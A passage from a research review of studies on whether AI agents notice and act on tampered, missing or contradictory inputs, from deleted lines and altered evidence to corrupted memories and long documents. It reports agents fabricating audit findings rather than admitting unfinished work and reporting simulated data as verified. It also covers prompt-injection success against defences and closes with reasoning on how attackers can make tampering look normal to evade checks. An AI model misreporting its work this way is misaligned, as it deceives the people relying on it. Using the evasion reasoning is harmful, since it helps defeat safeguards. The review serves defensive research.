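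Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which falls when a model misses a deleted line or lists a line that is still there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40.0% on code. Inserted lines were far easier to find. When the researchers added lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

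The researchers suggest that models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of a text to other parts. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama-4-Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits the explanation, although a marker would also help any reader who was skimming.

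Models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that scattered gaps keep interrupting a model as it reproduces the missing text, while heavy deletion leaves longer gaps that it can fill all at once. Some of the drop may come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines and always lists four lines that aren't missing. Its F1 is 87% when 100 lines are missing but 73% when ten are, even though it finds the same share of them.

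Version (c) of the revenue report is missing only 0.75% of its rows, far less than a tenth. But these models are from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. An agent with both files could also run a program to compare them line by line.

### Turning an absence into a list

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a more realistic task. Some doctors use software that drafts clinical notes from a recorded consultation, and a second model may then review the note against the transcript. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one that had a single fault. The fault was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

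Across eight ways of prompting the reviewer, it ranked the faulty note below the good one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the fault was an addition or alteration, counting ties as half. When the fault was an omission, it did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance.

In practice, a reviewer sees one note and has to decide whether to flag it. Replacing the question "is anything missing?" with a list helped. The model first lists the facts in the transcript, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and then looks for each one in the note. The table compares two ordinary reviewers with two that use a list. The last column converts the rates into d′, which measures how well an observer can tell two things apart.

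| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the note, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| Pass or fail the note, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.3 |
| List the facts, then check each in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| List and check within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

Asking for a verdict instead of a score mostly made the reviewer more suspicious, while the list made it better at telling the notes apart. Fox and colleagues set the thresholds for the two list methods after seeing results, so those figures may somewhat overstate how well the methods work. The one-prompt method also had more room to reason than the ordinary reviewers. Even so, the better method missed almost two-thirds of the omissions. Both methods failed when a note still mentioned the deleted fact elsewhere.

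The list has to come from a complete source. Fox and colleagues had the transcript, but an agent that made its list from version (c) would list 1,191 sales and find every one of them. The agent would need a separate record that the attacker had not changed.

### Altered, removed and diluted evidence

How much harm a change does is a separate question from whether it is noticed. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, had two small models check claims against news evidence after altering the evidence in four ways. Shah changed details in the sentences most relevant to the claim, deleted those sentences, deleted sentences at random, or replaced some sentences with unrelated text.

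Altering details did the most harm, and adding unrelated text did the least. Shah tested two severity levels, 40% and 70%. For English claims, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 80.0% with intact evidence. At the 40% level, it fell to 55.8% when relevant sentences were deleted and to 22.1% when they were altered. Altering them at the 70% level lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 16.8%.

Accuracy here is the share of false claims that the model labelled "refuted". An answer of "not enough evidence" after a deletion counted as wrong, even if it was sensible. Some of the errors after deletions are therefore probably admissions that the evidence was insufficient, while altered evidence may support a definite wrong verdict. The models couldn't look anything up, so the experiment measures how much they depended on the evidence, not whether they would have checked it.

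An explanation can be well argued even when it relies on a false document. Two stronger models graded the explanations by how well they used the evidence provided. With altered evidence, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 16.8%, but one grader's average score for its explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25.

Models also overlook faults that are visible in the evidence. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) found this in tests on computer networks, reported in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* In these tests, after agents change the settings of several routers, software collects the routers' readings in a dossier, and a model decides whether they show that the change worked.

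Zhang and colleagues took six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each. The first version contained an outdated reading, and the second attributed a reading to a command that was not on the agreed list. The third included a later reading that contradicted an earlier one, and the fourth presented a summary as raw output. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every dossier three times. Both accepted all 24 altered dossiers every time, along with the six sound ones. A simple rule-based checker accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones.

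The comparison favours the checker, because Zhang and colleagues wrote it to find exactly these four faults. It would miss a fifth kind. But the models were given the contradictory readings and still approved the dossiers. They also gave the same verdict three times, which suggests that repeating the question would not have helped.

### How much tampering does it take?

Zou (2026) reports in *Can an LLM dream?* that a frontier model also stores plausible false details as fact. The experiment tested a theory that dreams help the brain generalise by replaying the day in distorted form. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation and rewrote its memory each night from the day's transcript. Before each rewrite, Zou corrupted between 5% and 40% of the messages. In one version, most of the corrupted messages contained plausible wrong details. In the other, passages or scattered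 words from *Moby-Dick* replaced or interrupted the messages. The table shows how many questions about the conversations the agent could later answer from memory.

| Messages corrupted | Plausible wrong details | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 5% | 76% | 78% |
| 10% | 71% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% |

Nobody had told the model to expect corruption. In one run with 40% random text, its memory contained nothing from *Moby-Dick* and 112 notes that marked content as corrupted. In one run with 40% wrong details, it contained only one such note.

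In 67 cases, wrong details had replaced some mentions of an answer, but at least one message still had the correct answer, so the agent could have caught the error by comparing messages in the transcript. It answered only 40% of these questions correctly, compared with 75% when nothing was corrupted. When random text had damaged the other mentions instead, it answered 79% correctly.

The table doesn't show that corrupting 5% of messages is harmless. At that level, corruption reached only about 6% of the messages that contained an answer. If damage grows in proportion, recall should fall by about three points, which is less than the normal variation between conversation histories. An attacker would not pick messages at random, and altering a single message could be enough if it held the one fact that mattered.

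Zou's agent could not reopen the original conversation when it answered. There seems to be no published experiment in which an agent holds a cheap copy, may pay to open the original, and faces different degrees of corruption in the copy. Several come close:

- The agents in Nakayashiki's memory experiments could open original records, but the memories were out of date, and the experiments did not vary how much of each memory was wrong.
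- *When Nothing Announces the Change (2026)* treats reuse of a stored note as a choice between trusting it, verifying it and solving the task again. Its notes are also outdated, and nobody has tampered with them.
- Yang and colleagues corrupted a sub-agent's summaries, but the summaries came without the source text.
- *Don't Lose the Thread (2026)* describes edits to an agent's working notes. The agent adopted a false plan without objection when the edit came right after planning. It often caught edits made midway through a task, while the full history was still available, and never recovered from edits to facts whose history it had already discarded. These are observations of individual cases, with no measured rates.

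The last of these suggests that access to the original matters a great deal, but only an experiment that varied both access and damage could show how the two interact. It would also have to confirm how much damage each copy contained. *In RAG We Trust? (2026)*, which alters names and numbers in retrieved passages, describes an early version that got the amount wrong. Its formula for the number of passages to corrupt never returned zero, so even the setting meant to leave every passage intact called for corrupting one.

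## Does an agent that notices a problem act on it?

An agent that notices a sign of a fault protects the user only if it then runs a check, finds the fault, corrects its answer and warns the user. Three studies from 2026 examined these later steps. Each found many cases in which a model could recognise a fault, or had evidence of one in its context, but still gave a wrong answer.

### Impossible statistics in a group chat

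Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models that can spot false statistics do so when they have to combine several sources. In each of more than a million trials, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave figures for the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The model had to reply with a single best estimate and a brief explanation.

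One source was an analyst, whose message came in six versions. In one, the analyst described a study of 2,400 accounts and reported 75% retention, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. Another had the same description but an interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which would require millions of accounts. The other four gave only the estimate, the method without statistics, or unsuitable technical jargon with or without statistics.

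Pradhan and Goley scored how far the analyst pulled the model's estimate away from the other sources' average. If the others averaged 46% and the analyst said 75%, an answer of 46% scored 0 and an answer of 75% scored 1. The table shows average scores when the analyst disagreed with all three other sources. In the last two columns, the prompt also told the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any inconsistencies.

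| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, told to verify | Impossible, told to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Without the extra instruction, impossible statistics influenced the models nearly as much as valid ones. But when the same models saw only the analyst's message and had to review it for statistical problems, they identified the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of cases.

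The valid and impossible versions described the method in the same words, so a difference in style can't have hidden the fault. A very precise number might also have pulled models' estimates towards it without making the analyst seem credible. To test this, Pradhan and Goley asked models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. Models chose the analyst in 76% to 100% of trials when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst gave only an estimate.

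In a marketing task, the analyst reported a probability too small for the experiment described, and models identified this flaw in at most 23% of reviews. Ignorance may explain this result, but it can't explain the one for customer retention.

The comparison also changed two things at once, since the reviewing model saw one source instead of four and was told to look for problems. The verification prompt partly separates the two effects. Pradhan and Goley conclude that this prompt made models more sceptical of everything, which fits most of the table. Opus 4.5 is an exception. Its trust in impossible statistics fell much further than its trust in valid ones, so not being told to look for problems seems to explain part of its gap.

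Five of the models produced reasoning that the researchers could read. In the retention task, these models questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of runs, and they still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of those runs. These rates are approximate because another model classified the reasoning, and it agreed only moderately with a human reader about which passages expressed doubt. Sonnet 4.5, for example, called an interval "suspicious" but still gave the analyst significant weight. The analyst put retention at 49% and the other sources put it at about 82%, and Sonnet settled on 52% to 55%.

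### Contradictions in failed runs

Agents on longer tasks also leave evidence unused. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents working on questions or programming tasks in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 68 of them (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input, but no agent acted on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

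A separate instance of Claude read each run from start to finish and followed a four-page protocol to record where the error began, what contradicted it and how the agents responded. It had to tie each step it cited to a specific place in the log. The researchers had tried the protocol on 20 runs and revised it, but they report no measure of agreement with human annotators. As a partial check, they compared Claude's annotations of 88 runs with existing human labels of the decisive mistake. Claude placed the error within one step of the human label in 59% of those runs. This comparison tests only whether Claude found the right error, so its judgments about the contradicting evidence remain unchecked. An annotator who knows that a run failed may also find the evidence more obvious than an agent would have at the time.

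The 88% figure is not the rate at which agents ignore contradictions, because the sample leaves out runs that succeeded after an agent used the evidence. Most of the errors came from the agents themselves (42% were wrong decisions and 26% were fabrications), and only one began in the outside environment. The study is therefore better evidence about how agents treat contradictions in general than about how they treat tampered inputs.

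An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the study's runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief.

*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026), which includes successful runs, tested three models with skills (instruction files that teach an agent a task) that contained inconsistencies. The models met the inconsistencies about equally often, but DeepSeek failed after following them in 12% of runs, Qwen in 24% and Haiku in 30%. DeepSeek recovered and succeeded in 56%, about twice as often as the others. According to the paper, this ranking appears only under its rule for selecting cases. Agents worked around contradictions far more often than promised capabilities that did not exist, which fits the difficulty models have with missing material.

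### Checking finished work

Agents readily check their own finished work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Each agent attempted each of 89 tasks three times. Three language models identified the point where an agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point and ran the official test to find out whether the solution had been correct before the agent checked it.

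The agents checked their solutions 99.5% of the time, although the basic prompt did not tell them to. The checks exposed an error in 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.4% of those. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but when a check found no error, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time.

Luo and colleagues counted an error as exposed if it appeared in a check's output, even if the agent overlooked it, so the unrepaired half includes errors that agents never noticed as well as errors they tried and failed to fix. They also used a generous definition of a check, which included listing a file to confirm that it existed.

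Checks exposed a smaller share of wrong solutions from GPT-5.5 (49.6%) than from the weaker Qwen3.5-9B (69.8%), perhaps because the stronger model's remaining mistakes were subtler. But GPT-5.5 repaired 75.5% of its exposed errors, while Qwen repaired only 23.7%. Together, these rates mean that GPT-5.5 caught and repaired about 37.4% of its wrong solutions, and Qwen about 16.5%.

These agents habitually checked their work, but the results don't show that they would check their inputs. An agent can test a finished program against its task description, and a failed test often prints an error message. The revenue report in version (c) comes with no description to test it against and no error message, so a script that totals it would pass any test based on the same file.

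The repair rate is even harder to apply to inputs. An agent can rewrite its own code, but if rows have been deleted from its input data, it may only be able to warn the user, and Luo and colleagues did not measure warnings.

### Why does the doubt get lost?

The explanation with the most direct experimental support is the demands of the task. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine request. The models corrected 80% to 99% of the claims when they saw them alone. When the claims a model had corrected were part of a task, it went along with 19% (Qwen3.5-Plus) to 90% (GPT-5.1) of them. The study used up to ten versions of the request for each claim, and the median number of tries before a model complied ranged from one to four, so these rates may overstate the effect of any single request.

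The models still seemed to have the knowledge they needed. Chen and colleagues calculated the difference in Qwen3.5-9B's internal activity between correcting a claim and complying with it. Adding this difference while the model was writing raised its correction rate from 0% to 58.2%. But their requests also discouraged unsolicited comments, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the models failed to object because they were focused on the task or because they lacked permission.

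*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) comes closer to separating them. It gave Minerva-7B, a small model, 25 falsehoods, each worded in several ways and always ending with a question that invited the correct answer. The model was wrong on 18 when the wording took the falsehood for granted, but on only three when it presented the falsehood as a false premise. This is suggestive at best, because the test covered only one small model and 25 facts.

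Agents may also have learned to defer to tools. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents could consult a graph neural network, a program that classifies items partly by their links to other items. They adopted its output almost entirely, and stronger models did so more completely. Training could encourage this. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for correct final answers raised its tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 turns, though a model can use a tool more often without trusting it more. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a training method that penalises steps in which retrieved material doesn't help, so the model learns to discard such material.

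Deference to tools can't explain the group-chat experiment, because the false statistics there came from a colleague. Deference to anything that reads like careful analysis would fit better. Training made OLMo more sensitive to the kind of method described, but hardly more sensitive to whether the numbers made sense. Pradhan and Goley followed the model through four stages of training, and the gap in influence between a suitable method and misplaced jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

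Another possibility is that a model's written reasoning doesn't determine its answer. Yang and colleagues' agents sometimes mentioned a conflict and then repeated the false value. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that agents failed to carry out an explicitly marked decision in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, so the doubt must usually disappear before the agent states its decision.

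*Lie to Me* (2026) found a similar drop between reasoning and answers. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their visible answers only 28.6% of the time. These results show where the gap occurs, but not why. The problem in the group chat persisted with reasoning turned off, so the reasoning did not create it.

The weakest of the four explanations is that agents lack a way to report doubt. The models in the group chat had room for an explanation, and they could also have given the analyst less weight. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gave agents a channel for reporting problems with a faulty program that graded their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it in 53.3% of episodes, and every other model used it less than half as often. Gemini also submitted a correct solution in 10 of the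 24 episodes with a report, so it wasn't merely giving up. But some of its reports concerned tasks with no known defect, so a reporting channel can also produce false alarms.

### When an attacker can leave the fault visible

If agents often fail to act on the faults they notice, an attacker doesn't always need to hide them. Suppose an agent notices a fault in 60% of runs and acts on it in 20% of those, so the attack fails in 12% of runs. Hiding the fault completely would then raise the attacker's success rate by at most 12 percentage points. If the agent acted on 90% of the faults it noticed, hiding the fault would raise the success rate by up to 54 points.

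The group-chat results suggest that some real cases are closer to the first of these. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29.4% of runs, more often than the other models with readable reasoning, and withheld its endorsement of the analyst in about half of those. It therefore withheld endorsement in only about 15% of all runs, even though it almost always identified the fault when reviewing the message alone. Someone planting a false report might need only to describe a method believably, even if they lack the skill to make the numbers consistent. This is an inference, because Pradhan and Goley wrote the messages in advance and nobody adapted them to get past the models.

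Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted unrelated search answers far less often than confusable ones, so an attacker still gains a great deal by avoiding an obviously wrong kind of answer. Hiding signs of a problem also matters more when a person or a separate program reads the agent's log, because a doubt the agent wrote down but ignored could still alert them.

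## How does the length of a document change the odds?

An agent has to find a fault before it can act on it, and its chance of finding one depends on how much material it has to search. A longer document takes more work to check in full. If someone has changed a fixed number of claims, those claims make up a smaller share of a longer document. A model may also read a long text less reliably than a short one. These effects usually occur together, so experiments on length are hard to interpret.

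### The arithmetic of spot checks

Suppose a document contains 20 claims, one of them false, and an agent has time to check five at random. Its chance of checking the false one is 5/20, or 25%. If the document contains 200 claims and still only one is false, the chance drops to 2.5%, and the agent would have to check 50 claims to get back to 25%.

If the share of false claims stays at 5%, so that ten of the 200 are false, length hardly matters. The chance that five checks include at least one false claim is then

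1 − (190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × 187/197 × 186/196) ≈ 23%.

Accidental errors often increase with a document's length, because someone who makes one mistake in every 20 claims will make more of them in a longer document. An attacker may need only one false claim, however long the document is.

Checking a claim can be worth the cost in a short document but not in a long one. Suppose 2% of documents contain one false claim, missing it costs $500, and each claim costs 25 cents to check. In a document with 20 claims, checking one saves an expected 0.02 × 1/20 × $500 = 50 cents, so the agent should check them all. In a document with 200 claims, checking one saves an expected 5 cents, so the agent should check none.

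These figures are based on the assumptions that the agent picks claims at random, that a check never misses a false claim, and that all claims take equal effort to check. Real agents don't pick at random. An anomaly cue would improve their odds, but in Nakayashiki's experiments, agents checked the crucial memory less often than they would have by chance when it was worded like a settled rule.

The figures also assume that the fault is a false claim. To find the missing rows in version (c) of the revenue report, the agent would have to pick sales from the company's database and look for them in the report. If nine of 1,200 sales were missing, five picks would include a missing one only 3.7% of the time. If nine of 120 were missing, the chance would be 33%. Comparing row counts would expose the gap in either report with about the same small effort.

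### Do agents read to the end?

An agent can also miss a fault because it never reaches that part of the document. Software often cuts a long tool return into chunks and sends only the first. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as code hosts and project trackers. Long returns were common, but no agent asked for a second chunk. Some agents may already have had what they needed, so the finding doesn't measure how often agents missed a check. It also comes from a single deployment.

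In a separate test, Petrova and colleagues gave five models a list of files and asked which one contained the relevant code. Accuracy changed by less than three percentage points when the right file was at the top of the list more often. The models could find the file anywhere in the chunk, so accuracy depended on whether the chunk included it.

Reading further can change what an agent does. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents had to act on a record, and in some runs a second matching record was on the next page of results. With an extra line in the prompt, Llama 4 Maverick never acted in the 52 runs where it fetched the second record but acted in 24 of the 28 where it did not. The line made seven of 36 agents selective in this way. It made another 16 less willing to act in general, but they rarely fetched the second page more often.

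The closest evidence that length itself affects how much an agent reads comes from *EvoIn* (2026), which trains agents on tasks such as checking claims against a document. Without this training, a model read the whole document before its first keyword search in 66.4% of tasks in a group with short documents (up to 120 lines) and in 24.3% of the remaining tasks. The training was based on instructions that included a rule to read short documents in full. It raised the rates to 88.3% and 45.1%, even when the prompt no longer contained the rule. The two groups of tasks may have differed in more than length. Searching a long document is often sensible, but a keyword search won't find a contradiction that the agent didn't think to look for.

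### Finding errors in longer documents

Models find fewer errors in long documents, even when told to look for them. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in Chinese financial documents. The 973 documents in the main set averaged about 4,500 words and 4.2 errors. A harder set of 24 averaged about 71,500 words and 3.5 errors, so errors were about 19 times as sparse. The best F1 score from any model was almost 60% on industry research reports, which are short, but 16.7% on company bylaws and 9.5% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents.

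Bond prospectuses differ from research reports in many ways besides length, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar drop for design documents longer than 5,000 characters, also with models that are now old.

As with *AbsenceBench*, some of the drop may come from how F1 is calculated, because a longer document has more correct sentences to flag by mistake. If a model finds 60% of errors and wrongly flags one correct sentence in 1,000, its F1 is about 73% with four errors in 200 sentences and 51% with four in 3,000.

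### When the model invents its findings

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) varied the number of documents instead of their length. They planted three changes in each of 150 academic papers: a typing error, a reversed claim (such as "deteriorations" for "improvements") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the changes in 60 of the papers.

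| Papers | Changes planted | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| 2, one at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 10, in batches of seven and three | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 48, in six batches of eight | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

The model never reported that it had failed to process the 48 papers. It returned neat tables of findings, with page numbers and supposed quotations, for phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster". A simple text search would have shown that none of these phrases appears in any of the papers.

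In the two smaller conditions, the model found nine of 12 absurd phrases, six of 12 typing errors and six of 12 reversed claims. This fits the evidence that agents reject obviously wrong values more readily than plausible ones, but with so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Batch size is a doubtful explanation for the collapse. The model found 15 of 21 changes in the batch of seven papers but failed on batches of only eight. It also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell overload from failed fetching. They tested one model and scored one run per condition. Their study is good evidence that a model can invent findings instead of reporting that its work is incomplete, but weak evidence about the effect of length.

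### Hidden instructions in long papers

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length more cleanly in *LongPIBench*, a study of prompt injection. They had a model review academic papers containing a hidden instruction to give a high score. They kept the paper, the attack and the model the same and varied only how much of the paper's genuine text they included. The table shows how often the attack succeeded without a defence and with two of the defences they tested: PromptLocate, which finds and removes suspicious passages, and MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist such instructions.

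| Text included | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

The figures for the full paper are identical to the main experiment's averages over all four tasks, which also included résumés, emails and code. For paper reviews alone, that experiment gives 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign 8B. The exact size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but it is large with either set of figures.

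Liu and colleagues don't know why extra text weakens these defences. It may dilute the signal a defence relies on, or the position of the instruction may matter. Newer models are also vulnerable. The strongest hand-written attack, which impersonates an authority such as a conference committee, succeeded in 61% of cases across the four tasks against GPT-5.6 with no added defence.

Programs that scan documents for hidden instructions also did badly. Some flagged nearly every document, including clean ones, and others missed every attack. Scanning a document in small segments reduced the misses but caused more false alarms, partly because each segment is another chance for one. If a scanner wrongly flags 2% of clean segments, independently of one another, it will flag 33% of clean documents with 20 segments and 98% of those with 200.

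In these experiments, a model read one long document in a single pass, with no tools for checking it. The experiments also tested hidden instructions rather than false figures, so the idea that extra text would help hide a false sales figure is only an inference.

### Rules that fade during a session

An agent's context also grows during a session, as messages and tool returns accumulate. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gave models eight formatting rules near the start of a simulated debugging session and tested whether the models still followed them later. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included a required incident number every time.

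The contrast between prohibitions and requirements was less clear in the other results. Mistral almost always obeyed bans on the first person and the word "however", but its compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%. Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag, even early in the session. Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules almost perfectly throughout.

A model may keep including a required phrase for longer than it obeys a prohibition because the phrase appears in each of its earlier responses as a reminder. Obeying a prohibition leaves no such reminder, and once the model breaks it, the earlier responses contain an example to copy. Gamage favours a different explanation, that accumulated text draws the model's attention away from the rules, but the experiment can't fully distinguish between the two explanations.

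Gamage's rules covered only formatting, and nobody has tested whether the pattern extends to input checks. If it does, a rule such as "never report a total you have not checked" may be unreliable. A requirement to write "I checked the total" in every answer might last longer, but the model could keep writing the sentence after it had stopped checking.

### Long reports saved as files

When a tool returns a long output, software often saves it to a file to avoid filling the agent's context, and the agent then has to decide whether to open the file. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues studied the effect (*Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, 2026) using 158 multiple-choice questions about PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. PHREEQC's reports are up to 847,000 characters long. Agents could also have the program write selected values to a second file, which gave those values to more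 digits.

When the software returned only a table of contents, three GPT models did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs, and mostly answered from the second file. In one run, that file listed an acidity (pH) of 2.75065, and the report listed 2.751. The agent cut the file's figure to 2.750 instead of rounding it to 2.751, so its answer was wrong.

Presenting the report through a table of contents, rather than putting it directly in the context, lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models showed no clear change. For GPT-5.2, Zhang and colleagues also continued the same completed simulations both ways, and accuracy was 9.4 points lower with the table of contents.

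Reminding agents to round correctly did not help. Telling them that the report was authoritative cut the share of unopened reports to below 2%, and agents that saw the correct value then used it about 99% of the time.

GPT-5.2 lost just as much accuracy on reports short enough to fit in its context, so length was not the direct cause. But length is a common reason for moving a report into a file, and an agent may then rely on a handier source. Both sources were correct here. If someone had tampered with the handier one, an agent that didn't open the report would have had nothing to compare it with.

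### Do agents spend their effort sensibly?

An agent can't check everything in a large collection, so it has to judge where more work will help. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared agents with people on 500 questions about 800 PDF documents, the longest of which had 859 pages. With the same search tool, people and the best agent, based on Gemini 3 Pro, both answered 82.2% of the questions correctly. People reached about 50% with their first query, but the agent reached about 12% and needed further searches to catch up.

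The study also measured how accuracy varied with effort. It sorted each searcher's questions from fewest steps to most, then kept a running count of how far the number of correct answers was above or below what that searcher's average accuracy would predict. The score is the distance between the highest and lowest points of the count. It is high when a searcher gets the quick questions right and takes many steps on the ones it gets wrong. People scored 14.6, and the agents scored between 22.9 and 73.2.

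A low score doesn't prove good judgement, because it can also mean that accuracy depended little on effort. People wasted effort too. They were right on 86% of the questions they answered in under a minute, but on only 68% of those that took more than ten minutes.

More reading did not guarantee better answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 80.6% of the questions correctly with the ordinary search tool. With a system that let it write its own code to go through the collection, it processed more than 270 million tokens, at a cost of $850, and answered 70.5% correctly.

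The documents were all genuine, and the agents spent their effort finding answers, not checking them. But the agents tended to continue unproductive searches, which suggests that they may also judge poorly which parts of a long document to check.

### What a test of length would need

No published experiment seems to have varied the length of a document and recorded whether an agent decides to check it. In the studies of planted errors, models were told to look for the errors, and the studies of long collections measured how well models searched for an answer.

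Researchers could adapt Nakayashiki's design by giving agents 60 inherited memories instead of six, while still letting them check only two. An agent choosing at random would then check the crucial record in 3.3% of runs instead of 33%. Researchers would need to compare the agents' results with that lower baseline, or they might mistake the effect of adding memories for a change in behaviour.

A test with documents would need several further controls:

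- Researchers should lengthen the same document with genuine material that has no bearing on the fault. One set of documents should keep the number of false claims fixed, and another should keep their share fixed.
- The fault should stay at the same relative position, and the software should deliver every document in the same way.
- The agent should be able to check individual claims against an original, at a fixed cost per claim.
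- The task should not mention errors. In a separate condition, the agent should be told to find the fault, to show whether it can recognise the fault at that length.
- Some documents should be intact, to measure false distrust.

The test should count the agent's tool calls, not its claims to have checked. Researchers would need about 290 runs at each document length to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the checking rate from 30% to 20%.

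## How can an attacker keep the check from being triggered?

If an agent checks an input only when something about it looks wrong, an attacker can avoid the check by making the input look normal. Some arithmetic shows why this could work even against an agent that weighs evidence and consequences correctly, if it has learned about tampering from clumsy attempts.

### What a missing cue tells the agent

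Suppose again that someone has tampered with 2% of an agent's inputs and that checking pays when the chance of tampering exceeds 1.25%. In the agent's experience, tampering is crude and leaves an anomaly cue, such as garbled text, 90% of the time. Clean inputs also contain a cue 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input without a cue has been tampered with is

(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.002 / 0.933 ≈ 0.2%.

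This is well below 1.25%, so the agent skips the check. But suppose the attacker is careful, and the tampering leaves a cue only 6% of the time. The true chance is then

(0.02 × 0.94) / (0.02 × 0.94 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.0188 / 0.9498 ≈ 2.0%.

The cue's absence now provides almost no information about the input. The check was worth making because it cost $5 and would have saved an expected $7.92. But the agent still relies on the 90% figure and estimates the saving at 86 cents, so it doesn't check. The table shows what happens to 1,000 inputs.

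| Inputs | Crude tampering | Careful tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered, with a cue | 18 | 1.2 |
| Tampered, without a cue | 2 | 18.8 |
| Clean, with a cue | 49 | 49 |
| Clean, without a cue | 931 | 931 |

If an attacker tampers carefully with 20 of 1,000 inputs, an agent that checks only inputs with a cue will check about 50. Nearly all of those will be clean, and the agent will miss almost 19 of the 20 tampered inputs. Checking the remaining 950 inputs as well would cost about $4,750 and prevent about $7,520 in losses.

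With these numbers, the agent should check inputs even without a cue if more than about 58% of tampering is careful. But it can't easily learn that share from experience, because careful tampering is the kind it misses.

An attacker can remove cues that something is wrong, which lowers the agent's estimate of p, the probability of a fault. The attacker can also choose a false claim that the agent's usual checks would not expose, or supply an answer so complete that the agent stops looking. Using a file the agent already trusts, or a very long document, may also help.

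### Attacks by content

Schlichtkrull classifies attacks on language models by whether the attacker addresses the model directly or leaves material for it to find, and by whether the message gives an instruction or supplies information. Attacks by content leave information for an agent to find. They need not contain a false statement, because an attacker can also mislead by leaving out details or presenting only one side.

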